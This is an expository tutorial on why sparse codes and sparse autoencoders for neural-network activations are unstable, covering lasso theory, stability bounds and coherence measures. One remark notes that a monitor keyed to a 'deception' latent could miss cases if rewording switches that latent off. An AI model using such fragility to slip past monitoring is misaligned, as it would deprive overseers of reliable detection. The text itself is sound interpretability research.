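# Why sparse codes of neural activations are unstable, and what theory predicts

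## Sparse codes, sparse autoencoders and what "unstable" means

A sparse code describes a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a much larger set. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) covers the mathematics of finding such codes, which has uses from medical imaging to genomics. Researchers also use it to interpret neural networks. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of n numbers, called the *activation* x, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Many image models compute such a list for every patch of an image. If x is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions, and people can say what each direction stands for (French text, percentages, citations of court cases), then the sparse code gives them a readable description of what the network represents at that point.

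The account is only as reliable as the choice of directions. Shifting x slightly, rewording the same sentence, or training the decomposition tool a second time can each change which directions are chosen, and therefore how we interpret the same network. Some of this instability comes from the mathematics of sparse codes and some from the particular tools.

### More directions than coordinates

The simplest way to read an activation, one coordinate at a time, mostly fails because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a network represents each concept, or *feature*, as a direction in the space of activations, and x is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give an example from an image model,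 where the activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball add up to something close to the activation for a picture of both. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that the hypothesis combines the claim that features add up linearly in x with the claim that a linear readout can recover each one.

A space with n coordinates has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more than n concepts. *Superposition* is the conjecture that networks store the extra concepts along overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, since a readout of one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), found that small trained networks use superposition despite this interference, for instance with five features arranged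 as a pentagon in a plane. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, links the idea to compressed sensing, the theory of how to recover a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries.

Superposition works because features are rarely active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible case, in which two independent features f₁ and f₂, each either 0 or 1, share a single coordinate x = f₁ − f₂. The readout takes f₁ to be active when x is positive and f₂ when x is negative, so it is wrong only when both are active and cancel. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, this readout recovers about 99% of each feature's variance, whereas no linear readout recovers more than half. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses the term *non-linear superposition* for features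 like these, which only a non-linear decoder can recover.

### One activation, two codes

Nobody knows a trained network's feature directions in advance, so researchers learn a set of candidates. The *dictionary* D is a matrix with n rows and m columns, and each column is an *atom* of length 1. A *code* for x is a vector z of m coefficients, nearly all of them zero, for which Dz approximates x. The *support*, or active set, S is the set of atoms with non-zero coefficients, and k is their number. Papers usually report the average of k over many activations as L0. The ratio m/n is the dictionary's *overcompleteness*. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) trains dictionaries of 12,288 atoms with k = 32 on GPT-2 small, a language model with 768 coordinates per activation. The overcompleteness is 16, and each code uses about 0.26% of the atoms.

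With more atoms than coordinates, many codes can describe the same activation, and a demand for sparsity does not always single one out. Take three coordinates and four atoms:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), d₄ = (2/3, 2/3, −1/3).

The activation x = (4, 4, 0) equals both 4d₁ + 4d₂ and 3d₃ + 3d₄. Both codes reconstruct x exactly with two active atoms, but they have no atom in common. If someone labeled the four atoms, the two codes would give unrelated descriptions of the same activation.

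If x moves slightly, to (4, 4, 0.1), its only exact two-atom code is 3.15d₃ + 2.85d₄. If it moves to (4.1, 3.9, 0) instead, the only exact two-atom code is 4.1d₁ + 3.9d₂. These two activations are 0.17 apart, about 3% of their own length, yet their best two-atom codes have no atoms in common. An activation's *margin* is its distance to the nearest point at which its support would change, and at (4, 4, 0) that distance is zero.

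The spark condition, used in *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), rules out exact ties by requiring that no two different codes with at most k active atoms give the same Dz. It holds only if every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent. The toy dictionary cannot meet it, because 2k is four and at most three atoms can be linearly independent in three coordinates. With 768 coordinates and k = 32, 2k is 64, so a dictionary can meet the condition but may not. Uniqueness does not protect a code against noise, so guarantees against noise require stronger conditions on the dictionary, such as low mutual coherence (no two atoms too similar) or restricted isometry (every small set of atoms nearly perpendicular).

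### Solving for a code, or computing it in one pass

Given D and x, the direct approach is to search for the code with at most k non-zero coefficients that minimises the error ‖x − Dz‖. The number of possible supports makes an exact search hopeless for large dictionaries, so people use substitutes. The *lasso* finds the z that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The penalty sets most coefficients exactly to zero, and λ controls its strength. In the toy example, the coefficients sum to 8 on atoms 1 and 2 but only to 6 on atoms 3 and 4, so for small λ the lasso breaks the tie in favour of atoms 3 and 4. *Orthogonal matching pursuit* (OMP) builds the support step by step. It first selects the atom whose inner product with x is largest in absolute value and subtracts that atom's best fit from x. It then adds the atom that best matches the remainder, refits the coefficients of all the atoms selected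 so far, and repeats until it has k atoms. On (4, 4, 0) it also selects atoms 3 and 4, whose inner products with x are 5.3, compared with 4 for atoms 1 and 2.

Both methods need a fresh computation for every activation. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) replaces the computation with a fixed formula, and learns the formula and the dictionary together:

a = Wx + b, z = σ(a), x̂ = Dz + c.

The encoder matrix W has one row for each atom, b and c are learned offsets, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. (Some versions subtract c from x before encoding.) Each learned unit, with its encoder row and its atom, is a *latent*. The word keeps the unit apart from a feature, since whether a given latent matches anything that the network itself represents is an open question. The number aᵢ is the latent's *pre-activation*, its score before the function σ determines whether it is active. Three choices of σ are common:

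- ReLU keeps aᵢ if it is positive and otherwise gives zero.
- JumpReLU keeps aᵢ if it exceeds a threshold θᵢ, learned separately for each latent, and otherwise gives zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero.

Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² over many activations. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs add a penalty on the size or number of active coefficients, while TopK SAEs fix that number.

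The two routes can give different codes even with the same dictionary. In the lasso and OMP, an atom's coefficient depends on which other atoms are active, because once one atom accounts for part of x, a similar atom has less left to explain. A ReLU or JumpReLU encoder computes each latent without regard to the others. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) doubt that such a simple encoder can reproduce the solutions of the optimisation problem at all, and results from Garg and colleagues support this doubt. With an optimisation like the lasso, a number of coordinates proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to recover k active features out of m. A linear readout needs a number that grows nearly as k², and adding a bias and activation function, as an SAE encoder does, barely reduces this number.

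### What people mean by "unstable"

Researchers call SAEs unstable in at least three senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

*Support stability* means that a fixed encoder keeps the same latents active after a small change to x, such as added noise or coordinates rounded to save storage. It depends only on the encoder and the size of the activation's margin. Yeung runs a check of this kind, called the "frozen-SAE test", and keeps it separate from retraining.

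Rewording leaves the encoder fixed too, but changes the text. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compare the latents active on a noun with and without adjectives in front of it. They argue that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the shovel latents should stay active. The network, rather than the experimenter, determines how far x moves. A latent may turn off because a small shift crossed a threshold, or because the network really represents the noun differently after an adjective. Adjectives also add meaning, so a paraphrase that adds none would be a stricter test.

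*Retraining stability* is the degree to which two separately trained SAEs agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) keeps the data and their order fixed and changes only the random seed that sets the initial weights. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) defines the stability of a single latent as the probability that a similar one reappears in an independent run. Nelson and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring two runs to agree on both the dictionary and the codes, apart from the order and sign of the atoms. Requiring both makes sense because they prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild the activations equally well and still produce different supports on a non-negligible share of inputs. The four atoms above show how this can happen.

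An SAE could therefore learn the same dictionary on every run even if many of its activations are close to a threshold. It could also have activations far from any threshold but a dictionary that no second run would reproduce.

Which sense of "unstable" matters depends on how the latents will be used. Labelling a large dictionary takes a lot of work, and Song and colleagues observe that researchers have to repeat it for each new SAE if the latents do not carry over between runs. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a "deception" latent activates will miss cases if a paraphrase can switch that latent off. Instability can also undermine edits to a model. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on the small language model Pythia-70M, using a classifier of people's professions that had learned to rely on gender. An annotator read the 67 latents behind the classifier's output and switched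 off the 55 that looked irrelevant to profession, which raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 24.4% to 76.0%. The edit will miss gender information if a small change in the input moves it to other latents, and after the SAE is retrained there may be no corresponding latents to switch off.

### Measures of agreement

The usual measure of overlap between two supports S and S′ from the same SAE is *intersection over union* (IoU, also called Jaccard overlap), the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in either. IoU falls faster than the fraction of latents that survive. If two codes have 32 active latents each and share 24, three quarters of the original latents have survived, but the IoU is 24/40, or 0.6. Bolik and colleagues also use a *lost-latent rate*, the fraction of originally active latents that are no longer active, which would be 25% here. Both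 measures ignore the size of the coefficients, so a barely active latent counts as much as the strongest one.

The *correlation of a latent with itself*, unlike the IoU, accounts for the size of the coefficients. Yeung passes original and altered activations for the same tokens through one SAE and correlates each latent's two series of values. If a latent switches on or off only where its coefficient is small, its correlation can stay near 1 while the IoU drops, so the two measures can give different results on the same data. For two separately trained SAEs, Yeung finds each latent's best-correlated counterpart in the other SAE and counts the latent as retained if the correlation exceeds 0.9. Yeung excludes latents active on 0.1% of tokens or fewer because they fire too rarely for a steady estimate.

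Researchers can also compare dictionaries directly, using the cosine similarity of their atoms, but must first pair up the latents, which have no natural order. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They run it once on the encoder rows and once on the atoms, and call a latent *shared* if both pairings give it the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. Song and colleagues report the *pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient* (PW-MCC), which is the mean absolute cosine between atoms under the best one-to-one pairing. A looser variant, the *mean maximum cosine*, matches every atom with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several atoms have the same neighbour. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this average next to the shared count,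 which is sensible because the same average can go with different counts. An average of 0.8 could mean that half of the atoms match at a cosine of 1.0 and half at 0.6, in which case at most half of the latents are shared, or that every atom matches at 0.8, in which case all of them could be shared.

*Explained variance* measures how well an SAE reconstructs its input activations. It equals 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the mean activation and E is an average over activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses the fraction alone, which is the variance left unexplained. Papers often report explained variance next to stability figures, but it doesn't measure which atoms the SAE used, and both codes for (4, 4, 0), for example, reconstruct it perfectly.

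## When a small shift changes the lasso's active set

If the dictionary D stays fixed and an activation x moves by a small vector v, we can determine exactly whether the lasso's support changes, because its code solves an explicit optimisation problem and every solution has to satisfy the same simple conditions. For a trained autoencoder, the answer depends on the particular encoder that training produced.

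### The conditions a lasso code satisfies

Write r = x − Dz for the *residual*, the part of x that the code leaves unexplained. Take a code z and change a single coefficient zᵢ by a small amount t. The error term ½‖r‖² changes by −t(dᵢ·r) + ½t², where dᵢ is the i-th atom. If zᵢ is positive, the penalty changes by λt, so the total changes by t(λ − dᵢ·r) + ½t². Unless dᵢ·r is exactly λ, some small t of the right sign lowers the total, and z was not the minimum. For a negative zᵢ the same argument gives dᵢ·r = −λ. If zᵢ is zero, moving it in either direction costs λ|t|, which pays off only if |dᵢ·r| is greater than λ. At the minimum, therefore:

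- dᵢ·r = λ · sign(zᵢ) for every active atom;
- |dᵢ·r| ≤ λ for every inactive atom.

Because the problem is convex, any code that meets these conditions is a minimum. Every active atom has the same absolute correlation with the residual, however large its coefficient. An inactive atom has *slack* λ − |dᵢ·r| and can enter the support only when that slack reaches zero. An active atom leaves the support when its coefficient reaches zero.

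The four-atom dictionary from the previous section illustrates the conditions. At x = (4, 4, 0) with λ = 0.1, the lasso gives atoms 3 and 4 a coefficient of about 2.94 each, which leaves a residual of (0.075, 0.075, 0). Atoms 3 and 4 each have a correlation of exactly 0.1 with this residual. Atoms 1 and 2 each have a correlation of 0.075, which leaves a slack of 0.025.

### One support per region

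Suppose we know the support S and the signs s of the active coefficients, and the active atoms are linearly independent. The first condition then determines the coefficients:

z_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹(D_Sᵀx − λs),

where D_S contains only the active atoms. This is a fixed matrix times x plus a fixed vector, so the code is an *affine* function of x for as long as the support and signs stay the same.

The support and signs stay the same while each coefficient in the formula keeps its sign and each inactive atom's correlation with the residual stays between −λ and λ. These conditions are linear inequalities in x, so the activations that share a support and sign pattern fill a polyhedron, a region with flat walls. Together, the polyhedra cover the space of activations. There are at most 3ᵐ of them, since each of the m coefficients is positive, negative or zero, and most of these patterns never occur.

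In the simplest case, there are as many atoms as coordinates, and the atoms are all perpendicular. *LASSO reloaded* (Berk, Brugiapaglia and Hoheisel, 2022) uses this case as an example. Each coefficient is the matching coordinate of x moved towards zero by λ, or zero if that coordinate was already within λ of zero. In two dimensions, this gives nine regions: a central square with no active atoms, four strips with one, and four corners with two. When atoms overlap, the boundaries between regions tilt and lie closer together.

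The conditions can also be described geometrically. The vectors whose correlation with every atom lies between −λ and λ form a polyhedron around the origin, and the lasso residual is the point of that polyhedron closest to x. The active atoms correspond to walls that the residual touches. Because the polyhedron is convex, the residual never moves further than x does. The same is true of the reconstruction Dz, which is x minus the residual. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, prove this bound on the reconstruction in a different way, and the bound requires no assumptions about the dictionary.

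So any instability in the lasso is in the code z, not in the reconstruction Dz. Even when several codes tie for the minimum, we can't detect a change of atoms from the reconstruction, because all the tied codes have the same residual and the same sum of absolute coefficients, as Berk and colleagues show.

### Two similar atoms

How far x must move to cross a wall depends on how similar the atoms are. Suppose two atoms, d₁ and d₂, have cosine similarity ρ ≥ 0, and x equals d₁. For λ < 1, the lasso gives d₁ a coefficient of 1 − λ and leaves d₂ at zero. The residual is λd₁, and its correlation with d₂ is λρ, so the slack of d₂ is λ(1 − ρ).

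Now move x. A shift along d₁ only changes the first coefficient. The shift that brings in the second atom soonest is perpendicular to d₁, in the plane of the two atoms and on the second atom's side. The second atom has a component of length √(1 − ρ²) in that direction, so a shift of length t raises its correlation with the residual by t√(1 − ρ²). It enters when this uses up the slack:

t* = λ(1 − ρ)/√(1 − ρ²) = λ√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)).

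Beyond that point both atoms are active, and solving the two equations for their coefficients gives z₂ = (t − t*)/√(1 − ρ²) and z₁ = 1 − λ − ρz₂. For λ = 0.1 the numbers are:

| Cosine ρ | Slack of the second atom | Shift at which it enters | Growth of its coefficient per unit of further shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.023 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 7.1 |

At ρ = 0.99, moving x by 0.7% of its length is enough to change the support. The slack falls a hundredfold between the first row and the last, but the required shift falls only about fourteenfold, because a shift barely affects the correlation of an atom nearly parallel to d₁.

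The new coefficient grows from zero, however. With ρ = 0.99 and a shift of 0.01, the second atom's coefficient is about 0.02 and the first's has fallen from 0.90 to 0.88. The support has grown from one atom to two, so its IoU with the original support is 0.5, but the code has moved by only 0.03. If x keeps moving in the same direction, the first atom's coefficient reaches zero at a shift of about 0.135, and after that only the second atom is active. The support then has no atom in common with the original, even though both coefficients changed continuously.

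The four-atom dictionary behaves the same way. At (4, 4, 0), where the exact two-atom codes tie, the support of the lasso with λ = 0.1 changes only after a shift of about 0.035, or 0.35λ. At (4.1, 3.9, 0), where the exact two-atom code has switched completely to atoms 1 and 2, the lasso still uses atoms 3 and 4 with a coefficient of 2.89 each, and has added atom 1 with a coefficient of 0.15. Atoms enter the lasso code gradually, whereas TopK and JumpReLU codes can jump.

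These distances are for a shift in the worst direction. A random shift in n coordinates has only about 1/√n of its length along any particular direction, or 1/28 for the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small. For ρ = 0.99, a random shift would have to be around 20% as long as x for its component in the critical direction to typically reach 0.007. But a large dictionary has thousands of inactive atoms, each with its own critical direction, and a random shift changes the support if it uses up the slack of any one of them.

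### How fast the code can move

In the two-atom example, the code moves faster as the atoms become more alike. Berk and colleagues prove a more general result about when the lasso solution is *locally Lipschitz*. This means that, near a given activation, moving the input by some distance moves the code by at most a constant L times that distance.

Their answer depends on the *equicorrelation set* J, which contains every atom whose correlation with the residual is exactly λ in absolute value. All the active atoms are in J, and so are any inactive atoms with no slack left. The paper compares three assumptions, each stronger than the one before:

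- *The solution is unique.* This is the case exactly when the active atoms are linearly independent and some vector y satisfies dᵢ·y = sign(zᵢ) for every active atom and |dᵢ·y| < 1 for every inactive one.
- *All the atoms in J are linearly independent.*
- *The active atoms are linearly independent and every inactive atom has positive slack,* so that J and S are the same set.

Under the second assumption, the solution is locally Lipschitz. Under the third, it is also continuously differentiable, and its support stays the same for small enough changes in x, λ or D. If an activation lies on a wall between two regions because an inactive atom's correlation with the residual has just reached the threshold for becoming active, the second assumption can hold but the third cannot. The code is then continuous at the wall but has a kink there.

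The constant depends on σ_min(D_J), the smallest singular value of the matrix formed by the atoms in J. It is the length of the shortest vector those atoms can produce with coefficients whose squares sum to 1, and it falls to zero as the atoms become linearly dependent. With σ_max for the largest singular value and |J| for the number of atoms in J, the bounds are:

- for a change in x alone, L ≤ 1/σ_min(D_J);
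- for a change in λ alone, L ≤ √|J| / σ_min(D_J)²;
- for a joint change in both, L ≤ (σ_max(D_J) + √|J|) / σ_min(D_J)².

The paper states the second bound as a corollary, and the first follows from the paper's formula for the solution's derivative at fixed λ. The paper's joint bound contains the norm of D_Jᵀr/λ, which equals √|J| because every atom in J has correlation ±λ with r. Under the third assumption, S replaces J throughout.

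For two atoms with cosine ρ, σ_min is √(1 − ρ), so the bound for changes in x is 1 at ρ = 0, 3.2 at ρ = 0.9 and 10 at ρ = 0.99. In the example above, once both atoms are active, the code moves 1, 3.1 and 9.97 times as fast as x, so this bound is nearly tight. The bound for λ can be much looser. At ρ = 0.99 it is 141, but when both coefficients are positive, changing λ moves the code at a rate of √2/(1 + ρ), which is about 0.7. The code reaches the bound of 141 only if the two coefficients have opposite signs.

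A unique code at one activation doesn't guarantee continuity, or even a unique code nearby, as a counterexample from Berk and colleagues shows. It uses three unnormalized atoms, (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, −2), and x = (1, 1). At λ = 1 the only solution is (0, 0.25, 0). The residual is (1, 0.5), and all three atoms correlate with it at exactly 1, so J contains three atoms in a two-dimensional space and they can't be linearly independent. As soon as λ drops below 1, a line segment of codes ties for the minimum. At λ = 0.9 it runs from (0.1, 0.275, 0) to (0, 0.325, 0.05), so a solver may report atoms 1 and 2, atoms 2 and 3, or all three. Moving x to (1.1, 1) with λ still at 1 has the same effect, and the codes (0.1, 0.25, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0.05) tie. Anyone checking a dictionary should therefore check J as well as S.

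### How much slack keeps inactive atoms out

A local result holds for "small enough" shifts but gives no threshold, so a usable guarantee requires the size of the slack. Mehta and Gray (2012) introduced the relevant quantity as the "s-margin" in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, and Sulam and colleagues call it the *encoder gap*. The second name is less confusing here because "margin" already means a distance in activation space, and this quantity is a difference between correlations.

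The gap τ is entry s + 1 in the list of all atoms' slacks, sorted from smallest to largest. If the code has k active atoms, the first k entries are zero, so with s = k the gap is the smallest slack of any inactive atom. A larger s ignores the s − k inactive atoms closest to entering. This is useful because a single inactive atom with almost no slack would otherwise make the guarantee worthless, even if all the others were far from entering.

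Sulam and colleagues prove that if the gap is more than 2ν, all the atoms counted in it stay inactive after any shift of x by at most ν. An inactive atom's correlation with the residual changes by at most ν because x moved, and by at most another ν because the reconstruction moved. A gap of more than ν is enough, though, because in the closest-point picture the residual as a whole moves by at most ν.

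They then bound the change in the code. Both the old and the new code use only the s atoms left out of the gap, so their difference has at most s non-zero coefficients. Restricted isometry with constant δ_s means that ‖Dz‖² is at least (1 − δ_s)‖z‖² for every such vector, and at most (1 + δ_s)‖z‖². Since the two reconstructions differ by at most ν, the codes differ by at most

ν / √(1 − δ_s).

For two atoms, δ₂ = ρ, and the formula agrees with the Lipschitz bound for changes in x. In the two-atom example at λ = 0.1, the 2ν condition guarantees that the second atom stays inactive for shifts below 0.05 at ρ = 0, 0.005 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.0005 at ρ = 0.99. The smallest shifts that actually activate it are 0.1, 0.023 and 0.007, so the guarantee is valid but becomes more conservative as the atoms become more similar.

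The result guarantees that the code stays sparse, but not that its support stays the same. If s is larger than k, some new atoms may enter. Active atoms may also leave, because the gap does not measure the size of their coefficients. To keep the whole support, every active coefficient must also be larger than the distance the code can move. With s = k, the two requirements together imply that the margin of x is at least the smaller of τ/2 and √(1 − δ_k) times the smallest active coefficient. A barely active atom can make this bound tiny even if every inactive atom has plenty of slack.

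The 2ν condition also never covers shifts larger than λ/2, whatever the dictionary, because slack can't exceed λ. Raising λ allows more slack but makes the code cruder. Sulam and colleagues see this trade-off in a handwritten-digit classifier with 256 atoms, which tolerates larger shifts with λ = 0.3 than with λ = 0.2. They also search for the most damaging shifts to a classifier built on synthetic sparse signals, with 120 atoms in 100 dimensions, and find that no label changes within the guaranteed radius.

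The theory passes these tests, but they are easier than a test on language-model activations. The synthetic dictionary has only 1.2 atoms for every coordinate, and the largest cosine between its atoms is 0.054. The dictionary for handwritten digits is not overcomplete, since it has 256 atoms and standard digit images have 784 pixels, and its training penalised overlap between atoms. The experiments also count the labels that stay the same, and a label can stay the same through many changes of support. Yeung's dictionary for GPT-2 small has 16 atoms for every coordinate, so it has far more inactive atoms that might have little slack.

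### When the dictionary moves instead

Mehta and Gray keep x fixed and change the dictionary, which is a much harder problem because every atom's correlation with the residual can change at once. Let x have length at most 1, and let D and D̃ be two dictionaries whose difference has spectral norm at most ε (no code of length 1 gives reconstructions more than ε apart). Write σ² for the smallest squared singular value of any s atoms taken from either dictionary. If the gap is more than τ and

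ε ≤ τ²λ/43,

then the atoms counted in the gap stay inactive, and the code moves by at most 3ε√s/(λσ²).

Mehta and Gray derive their result about the support from the lasso objective. They first show that close dictionaries have close minimum values of the objective, which implies that the two reconstructions have similar lengths. They then show that the reconstructions themselves are close, which lets them bound the inactive atoms' correlations with the new residual. The proof bounds the squared distance between the reconstructions by a multiple of ε, so the distance is at most of order √ε. The permitted change in the dictionary therefore shrinks with the square of the gap.

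The theorem permits only very small changes. With λ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.05, it allows ε up to about 0.000006, whereas the result for a shifted activation covers shifts up to 0.025, more than 4,000 times as large.

A second theorem by Mehta and Gray guarantees that the support stays exactly the same. It requires every active coefficient to exceed τ and every inactive atom to have slack of more than τ, with no exceptions for atoms close to entering. In return the permitted ε grows in proportion to τ instead of τ²:

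ε ≤ τσ² / ((s + σ²)/λ + √s + σ²).

With s = 32, σ² = 0.5 and the same τ and λ, this allows about 0.00008, about 13 times more than the first theorem does.

Neither theorem is much use for comparing two separately trained autoencoders. Two unit-length atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.9999 are 0.014 apart, which is far beyond both limits, and Paulo and Belrose count latents as shared from a cosine similarity of just 0.7. The theorems give sufficient conditions, so the codes may still be similar when the limits are exceeded, but that similarity would need another explanation.

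### The theorem that sparse algorithms are not stable

Each of these results shows that the lasso is stable under some condition. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) prove in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* that an algorithm cannot be both sparse and stable, which seems to contradict these results. They call this a "no-free-lunch" theorem. Their proof for the lasso appears in an earlier paper, *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008).

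The setting is regression, where an algorithm learns weights that predict a label from a list of features. Stability here means *uniform stability*, which measures how much the error on a test point can change when we remove one sample from the training set and train again. The algorithm has a stability bound β if this change never exceeds β, for any training set, removed sample or test point. For a useful algorithm, β should shrink as the training set grows. Ridge (or Tikhonov) regression, which penalizes squared weights, achieves this, and its β falls in proportion to one over the number of samples.

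The lasso's β is as bad as possible. Xu and colleagues compare β with a "trivial bound", the largest error the algorithm can make with any permitted training set on any test point whose correct label is zero. More data does not reduce this bound, because the worst samples can repeat. They prove that if we double the features, the lasso's β is at least the trivial bound of the original problem.

The proof relies on duplicated features. We start with the training set and test point that give the worst error, and add an identical copy of every feature. We then add one more sample, with label zero, on which the original features are all zero and the copies have the values of that test point. On this enlarged training set, the lasso can put all its weight on the originals and predict the new sample perfectly. Without the new sample, the originals and the copies are indistinguishable, so putting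 all the weight on the copies is just as good. That solution makes the worst possible error on the sample we removed.

For example, suppose we fit a lasso to two samples with two features each. In the first sample, both features are 1 and the label is 1. In the second, the features are 0 and 1 and the label is 0. With λ = 0.1, the lasso's weights are (0.9, 0), and it correctly predicts 0 for the second sample. Without the second sample, the weights (0, 0.9) fit equally well, but they predict 0.9 for it. A tie-breaking rule doesn't solve the problem. If the solver always prefers the first feature, swapping the feature values in the second sample causes the same error. Splitting the weight equally would halve the error, but it uses two features where one would do, which is the loss of sparsity that the theorem describes.

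In sparse coding terms, the vector of labels is x and each feature is an atom. Each sample is a coordinate, so removing a sample deletes that coordinate from x and from every atom. In the example, x is (1, 0) and the atoms, before scaling to length 1, are (1, 0) and (1, 1). These atoms are linearly independent, so Berk and colleagues' theorem applies and small shifts of x change the code gradually. Deleting the second coordinate makes the atoms identical, so they are no longer independent and the theorem no longer guarantees gradual change.

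The two theorems are therefore compatible. The Lipschitz result applies to small shifts of x with one fixed dictionary whose relevant atoms are independent. Uniform stability requires a single bound that holds for every dictionary, including those with exact duplicates, and for changes to the dictionary as well as x. The Lipschitz result gives no such bound, because 1/σ_min grows without limit as atoms approach each other.

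The 2008 paper also proves that the lasso is robust in a different sense. Suppose someone shifts each atom by up to a distance c to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. The worst shift moves every atom parallel to the residual and adds c|zᵢ| to the error for each atom, so the code with the smallest worst-case error minimises ‖x − Dz‖ + cΣ|zᵢ|. This is the lasso, except that the error is not squared and λ changes accordingly. The lasso can therefore protect the reconstruction Dz well against errors in the dictionary and still be unreliable about which of two similar atoms it uses.

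### What carries over to a fixed dictionary

The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't show that interpretability researchers' codes are unstable when they use one trained dictionary, because they don't delete coordinates or face the worst possible dictionary. If the atoms in J are independent at every activation, the code is continuous everywhere and affine on each of finitely many regions, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant over the whole space. That constant may still be large. Two atoms with cosine 0.9999 can make it 100 or more, and a larger group of atoms can be nearly dependent even if no two of them are similar.

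The role of duplicates does carry over. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, a 2025 paper on variable selection, uses the term "substitutes" for features that can replace each other and leave an equivalent model. In its example, features 1 and 2 are redundant with each other, and so are features 3 and 4, so there are four equally good models with two features each. Near-duplicate atoms in a dictionary create the same kind of choice, and a small shift in x can determine which atom is active. IoU doesn't distinguish the exchanges that matter to an interpreter from those that don't. An exchange matters little if the two atoms would get the same label, but if they have different labels, or if a monitor watches only one of them, it changes the conclusion even though the reconstruction stays almost the same.

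A penalty on squared coefficients spreads weight across near-duplicate atoms. The elastic net adds this penalty to the lasso's, and its codes are somewhat less sparse as a result. Even a perfectly stable code can use the wrong atoms, so stability does not show that the support is correct.

A sparse code also depends on the dictionary, and we can't see how much while the dictionary is held fixed. In *The Fragility of Sparsity*, Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2026) measure this dependence in economic data, where researchers use the lasso to select control variables. They rewrite the controls in ways that don't affect ordinary least squares, for instance by changing which of several redundant columns to drop. In a study of abortion and crime, there are about 3 × 10¹² ways to do this. In a random sample of these, the estimated effect on violent crime ranged from −0.109 to −0.216, compared with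 −0.160 in their replication of the original analysis. Across their applications, such choices can move the estimates by two standard errors or more. These choices leave the data unchanged but change the set of directions in which the lasso looks for a sparse description. Training a second autoencoder changes that set too.

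## What coherence and restricted isometry guarantee

We can only say whether a sparse code uses the right atoms if we assume something about how the activation arose. The usual assumption is that x = Dz* + w, where z* is a true code with k non-zero coefficients on a support S, and w is noise of length at most ε. We can then ask when the lasso or OMP finds S. The answer also tells us about stability. If a method finds S under any noise of length up to ε, then shifting the activation doesn't change the support it finds, as long as the noise plus the shift has length at most ε.

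### Measuring the overlap between atoms

The *mutual coherence* μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms:

μ = max |dᵢ·dⱼ| over all i ≠ j.

In the four-atom dictionary from the first section, atoms 3 and 4 overlap most, and μ is 7/9.

The *restricted isometry constant* δ_s, which appeared in the previous section's bound on how far a code can move, measures the overlap within groups of s atoms. It is the smallest δ that keeps ‖Dz‖² between (1 − δ)‖z‖² and (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every code z with at most s non-zero coefficients. If δ_2k is below 1, the spark condition holds for codes with k atoms. The four-atom dictionary violates that condition for k = 2, so its δ₄ is at least 1.

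A lemma in Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad (2009), in *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise*, connects the two measures:

δ_s ≤ (s − 1)μ.

The bound comes from expanding ‖Dz‖² into Σzᵢ² plus the cross terms zᵢzⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ). Each cross term is at most μ(zᵢ² + zⱼ²)/2 in absolute value, and each coefficient has s − 1 partners, so the cross terms add up to at most (s − 1)μ‖z‖². The bound covers the worst case, where every pair in the group overlaps by the full μ and none of the overlaps cancel, so it is pessimistic for most dictionaries.

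The coherence μ is easy to compute. A dictionary with 4,096 atoms has 8.4 million pairs, and one matrix multiplication gives all their cosines. Restricted isometry depends on larger groups of atoms, and the same dictionary has about 3 × 10⁹⁶ groups of 40, too many to check one by one. *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira and Dobriban, 2012) proves that testing a matrix for restricted isometry is NP-hard, and *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2012) proves the same for computing the constant. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) extends the result to approximate tests, for every δ between 0 and 1, but leaves open how hard the problem is for typical random matrices. Disproving restricted isometry can be much easier than certifying it, since one group of badly overlapping atoms is enough.

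### When the lasso adds a false atom

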